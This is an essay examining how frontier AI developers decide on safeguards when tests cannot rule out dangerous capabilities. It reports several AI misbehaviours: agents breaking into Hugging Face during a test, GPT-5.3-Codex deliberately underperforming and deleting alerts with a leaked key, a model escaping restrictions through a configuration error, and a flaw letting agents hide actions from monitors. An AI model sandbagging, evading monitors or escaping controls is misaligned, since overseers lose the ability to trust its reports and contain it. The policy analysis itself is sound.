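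The developer then tests its models for the ability, usually during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some stop customers from misusing the model, and others protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's controls. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' frameworks, found that all three had conditions for halting development if the safeguards were not good enough.

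Tests often give no clear answer, so a framework also needs a rule for uncertain cases. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI has also chosen to add safeguards in uncertain cases, deciding model by model, and calls this a precautionary approach.

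OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show the reasoning most clearly. They use "canary thresholds", which are passing scores on skills that a dangerous model would need but a harmless one might also have. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time. A failure would lower the probability of danger to 0.9%, nearly settling the question, but a pass would raise it only to 21%. The 10% is invented, and a real developer would have no good way to choose it, but with these pass rates a failure changes the odds of danger more than a pass does, whatever the starting figure.

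### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model, without proof that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks related to CBRN weapons, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still investigating whether the model had crossed the threshold that would require ASL-3, and it noted that such investigations take longer as models approach a threshold.

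The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' prompts and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

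The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic lets some vetted organisations bypass them. The classifiers also need extra computing power, which the company called "moderate" without giving a figure. Anthropic could remove the protections later if it found the model was below the threshold. Another reason it started early was to practise using the safeguards before it was certain to need them.

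Anthropic did say it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its May 2025 policy still did not publicly define it. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and referred to an October 2024 revision. The change may have been reasonable, but it made the company's conclusion harder for outsiders to check.

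Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. The company said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. But OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

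The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier OpenAI model. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months, and thought that a beginner would still need laboratory skills.

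OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and had experts review suspicious ones. A rule that broad will also turn away some honest biologists, though OpenAI did not say how many. One of its researchers, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections, even though he couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the decision as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent* criticised OpenAI's standard for securing the model's weights as so vague that nobody outside the company could test a claim to have met it. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.

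### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI expected the same problem to arise in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, it judged that its November 2025 model fell short of High but warned that capabilities were still rising quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's canary thresholds. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

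OpenAI said these passes were necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack and respond, and they were tidier than real ones. Irregular, a security company, also tested the model on multi-stage attacks with more realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. If a High model must be able to carry out such attacks, that result could have ruled out the rating. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway, which was consistent with its standard because the test results conflicted and it could not be sure which tests best represented a real attack.

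OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in public. He wrote that the model "hits" High, while OpenAI said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI's precautions mostly burdened security researchers, whose legitimate work can look like an attack. OpenAI monitored accounts and required people who often used the riskiest functions to prove their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that the company would send suspicious requests to an older, less capable model and expected this to affect very little traffic.

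### Astra, from suspicion to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It still paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

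The announcement came a few weeks after a serious accident. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI now had two reasons to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what it did and part of what this cost:

- It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
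- It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- It left many other research tasks paused until engineers could move them to safer systems.
- It spent roughly 20% as much computing power on monitoring as on the work that it monitored.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence that had been missing in August. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

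Successful attacks allowed OpenAI to replace "cannot rule out" with a positive finding. Further tests could hardly have established as firmly that Astra was safe, because a failed attack doesn't show that a model is incapable of attacking. The positive finding still required some judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described successes against only a few.

Because OpenAI acted on the suspicion, it introduced its stricter controls 25 days before it was confident it needed them. It then restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned other users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. These limits also had a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a motive to relax the limits.

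### Why tests leave the question open

A test result depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time might bring out abilities its staff did not see. Models may also underperform deliberately. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave poor answers to science questions on purpose, and found cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned avoiding limits on its release. In the earlier example, if dangerous models failed the test 30% of the time instead of 5%, a model that failed would have a 5% chance of being dangerous instead of 0.9%.

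Other faults make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI counts a simulated attack as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass 81% of the time, but a real attacker might get only one try before the defenders reacted. In one exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key left in a log by mistake, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed. It is hard to say which result was more realistic, since people also leave keys in the logs of real networks.

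Experiments with people avoid some of these problems because they measure what users can do with a model's help. The strongest one on biology is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, some with access to AI models and the rest with only ordinary internet sources. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

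Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a drop of about a quarter in their likelihood of success and a doubling of it. If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling, it could not have determined from this trial whether the models had reached that threshold.

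A larger trial would help, but it would take time. Researchers would need roughly three times as many participants, or about 480 people, to bring the top of the interval below 2 with the same central estimate. Even that may be too few, because some of the uncertainty comes from differences between the tasks, which adding participants would not reduce. The existing trial's results came out months after Anthropic and OpenAI had made their decisions, when both companies already had newer models. The results don't establish whether the precautions of 2025 were necessary.

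Tests can also become too easy to measure what a model can do. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos could, half the time, complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. It warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, because few of them are that long. Suppose a test has eight tasks of more than 16 hours, and a model completes six. A standard 95% interval for its success rate runs from 35% to 97%, so the testers can't tell whether it fails most such tasks or hardly any. They could write more long tasks, but skilled people would have to spend days on each to establish how long it takes.

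### The burden of proof

Developers can rule out almost nothing in the strict sense. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would mean 10,000 incidents across a million tasks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, whereas an earlier model tried in 56% of comparable tests. This is a large improvement, but it cannot show that Astra would never try.

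In practice, developers use "rule out" to mean that a model is well below a threshold on tests they trust. For example, OpenAI ruled out a High rating in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model did not perform like a competent research engineer. This looser meaning keeps the standard usable, since under a strict one every model would need every safeguard. It also gives more influence to whoever decides which tests to trust.

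At present, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether danger has been ruled out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, which puts the burden of proof on them. Drug companies bear a similar burden, but a regulator decides whether they have met it. An AI company usually sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and judges its own safeguards, with billions of dollars at stake. Outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular provide evidence but have no say in the decision.

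The developers' record is still better than this arrangement would suggest. In each of the four decisions, the company applied the stricter safeguards when it could have cited the lack of proof as a reason to wait, probably because the burden of most of these safeguards was small compared with the harm. As with other measures against AI catastrophe, a small probability of danger can justify a filter that imposes little burden, so being unable to rule out the danger is reason enough to add one. It is a poor reason to halt all work for a year, which would require a much larger probability.

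OpenAI applies a similar rule to individual alarms. When its monitors flag that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule works because a short pause does little harm and is easy to reverse.

This kind of break-even calculation includes harm to everyone. A company that counted only its own losses would require a higher probability before acting, and an even higher one if it also feared losing customers to a rival.

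### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and to stop if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

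The company mainly argued that if one careful developer paused, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that, with the existing science of testing, it could neither rule out serious danger from its models nor show enough danger to persuade governments or other companies to act. It also thought that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a hostile state.

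The argument about pace depends on how rivals respond. Suppose two developers each create a 1% chance of disaster a year. If one stops and the other speeds up to take its customers, the total danger falls unless the risk from the second at least doubles. But if the second developer started at 4%, an increase of only a quarter, to 5%, would cancel the benefit. Anthropic's case is therefore strongest if its competitors are much more dangerous than it is, and every developer has a reason to believe that about its competitors.

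Critics thought the promise had been valuable because it was inconvenient. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine he feared that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment raising the alarm. Painter's criticism seems the more serious, because a Risk Report may describe a danger accurately, but readers can't tell in advance what finding would make the company stop.

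Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that the earlier promise also had an exception, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without such safeguards. He explains why such promises are weak by comparing safety to a public good, because one company pays for precautions that benefit everyone. In laboratory games modelled on climate change, players who knew exactly where a catastrophic threshold lay could cooperate to avoid it. When its location was uncertain, they invested too little, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position, since none of them can say exactly when a model becomes dangerous.

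Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, governments and others would file their planned responses to specified crises. A company that did nothing when its own trigger was reached might lose a financial bond, which would make it costly to abandon a promise quietly. The scheme would not help if nobody could measure the trigger.

### Acceptable risk in the European code

The European Union's AI Act puts some legal pressure on these decisions by imposing duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the code and a Californian transparency law.

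Companies that sign the code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests and safeguards. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must respond, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

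The safety margin serves the same purpose as "cannot rule out". If a developer thinks its tests may miss a fifth of a model's ability, it can treat a score of 80 as 100. A margin stated as a number is more precise than a general appeal to precaution, and it lets outsiders ask why the margin is a fifth and not a half. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin or the level of acceptable risk, so the developer still chooses both.

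The duty not to proceed applies whatever a company's rivals are doing, which makes it firmer than Anthropic's revised policy. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this part of the Act in August 2026, so it can at least ask a company to justify its decision.

Coverage is a weaker point in how OpenAI has applied these rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its released models, but it covers models in internal use only when they might get around human oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test inside OpenAI, so a process that began only at release would have started too late.

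### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, another OpenAI model escaped some of its restrictions. The research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

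*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers have long used such arguments in industries where failures kill people. For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the model will not reach the internet. Three smaller claims, each needing its own evidence, could support it: that the model runs on isolated computers, that monitors would detect an attempt to escape, and that staff would stop the run in time.

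Writing the argument down helps reviewers find assumptions that the claims share. If each of the three protections fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. Adding a 1% chance of a flaw that defeats both the isolation and the monitoring would make the combined risk about five times as high.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

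OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing its guidelines. By then it had barred the training systems from the internet and had teams of its own models try to break out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's standards. It also reported that these requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither body is a regulator.

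With a capability threshold, a developer asks whether it can rule out a dangerous ability. In a safety case for a model like Astra, which plainly has such an ability, the developer must instead argue that the safeguards will hold. Tests of safeguards also have gaps. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. If an attacker's attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has further protections behind the refusals, and a good safety case would have to show that they don't fail for the same reasons as the refusals. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard, because models behave in new and complex ways as they become more capable.

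In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case was once evidence that its writers understood the system, but may no longer be when companies work under time pressure and use AI to draft the text. They want the person who approves a model to show that they understand the system by explaining the safety case's argument, predicting what would happen if part of it failed, and stating what they do not understand. The researchers have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone who makes such decisions.
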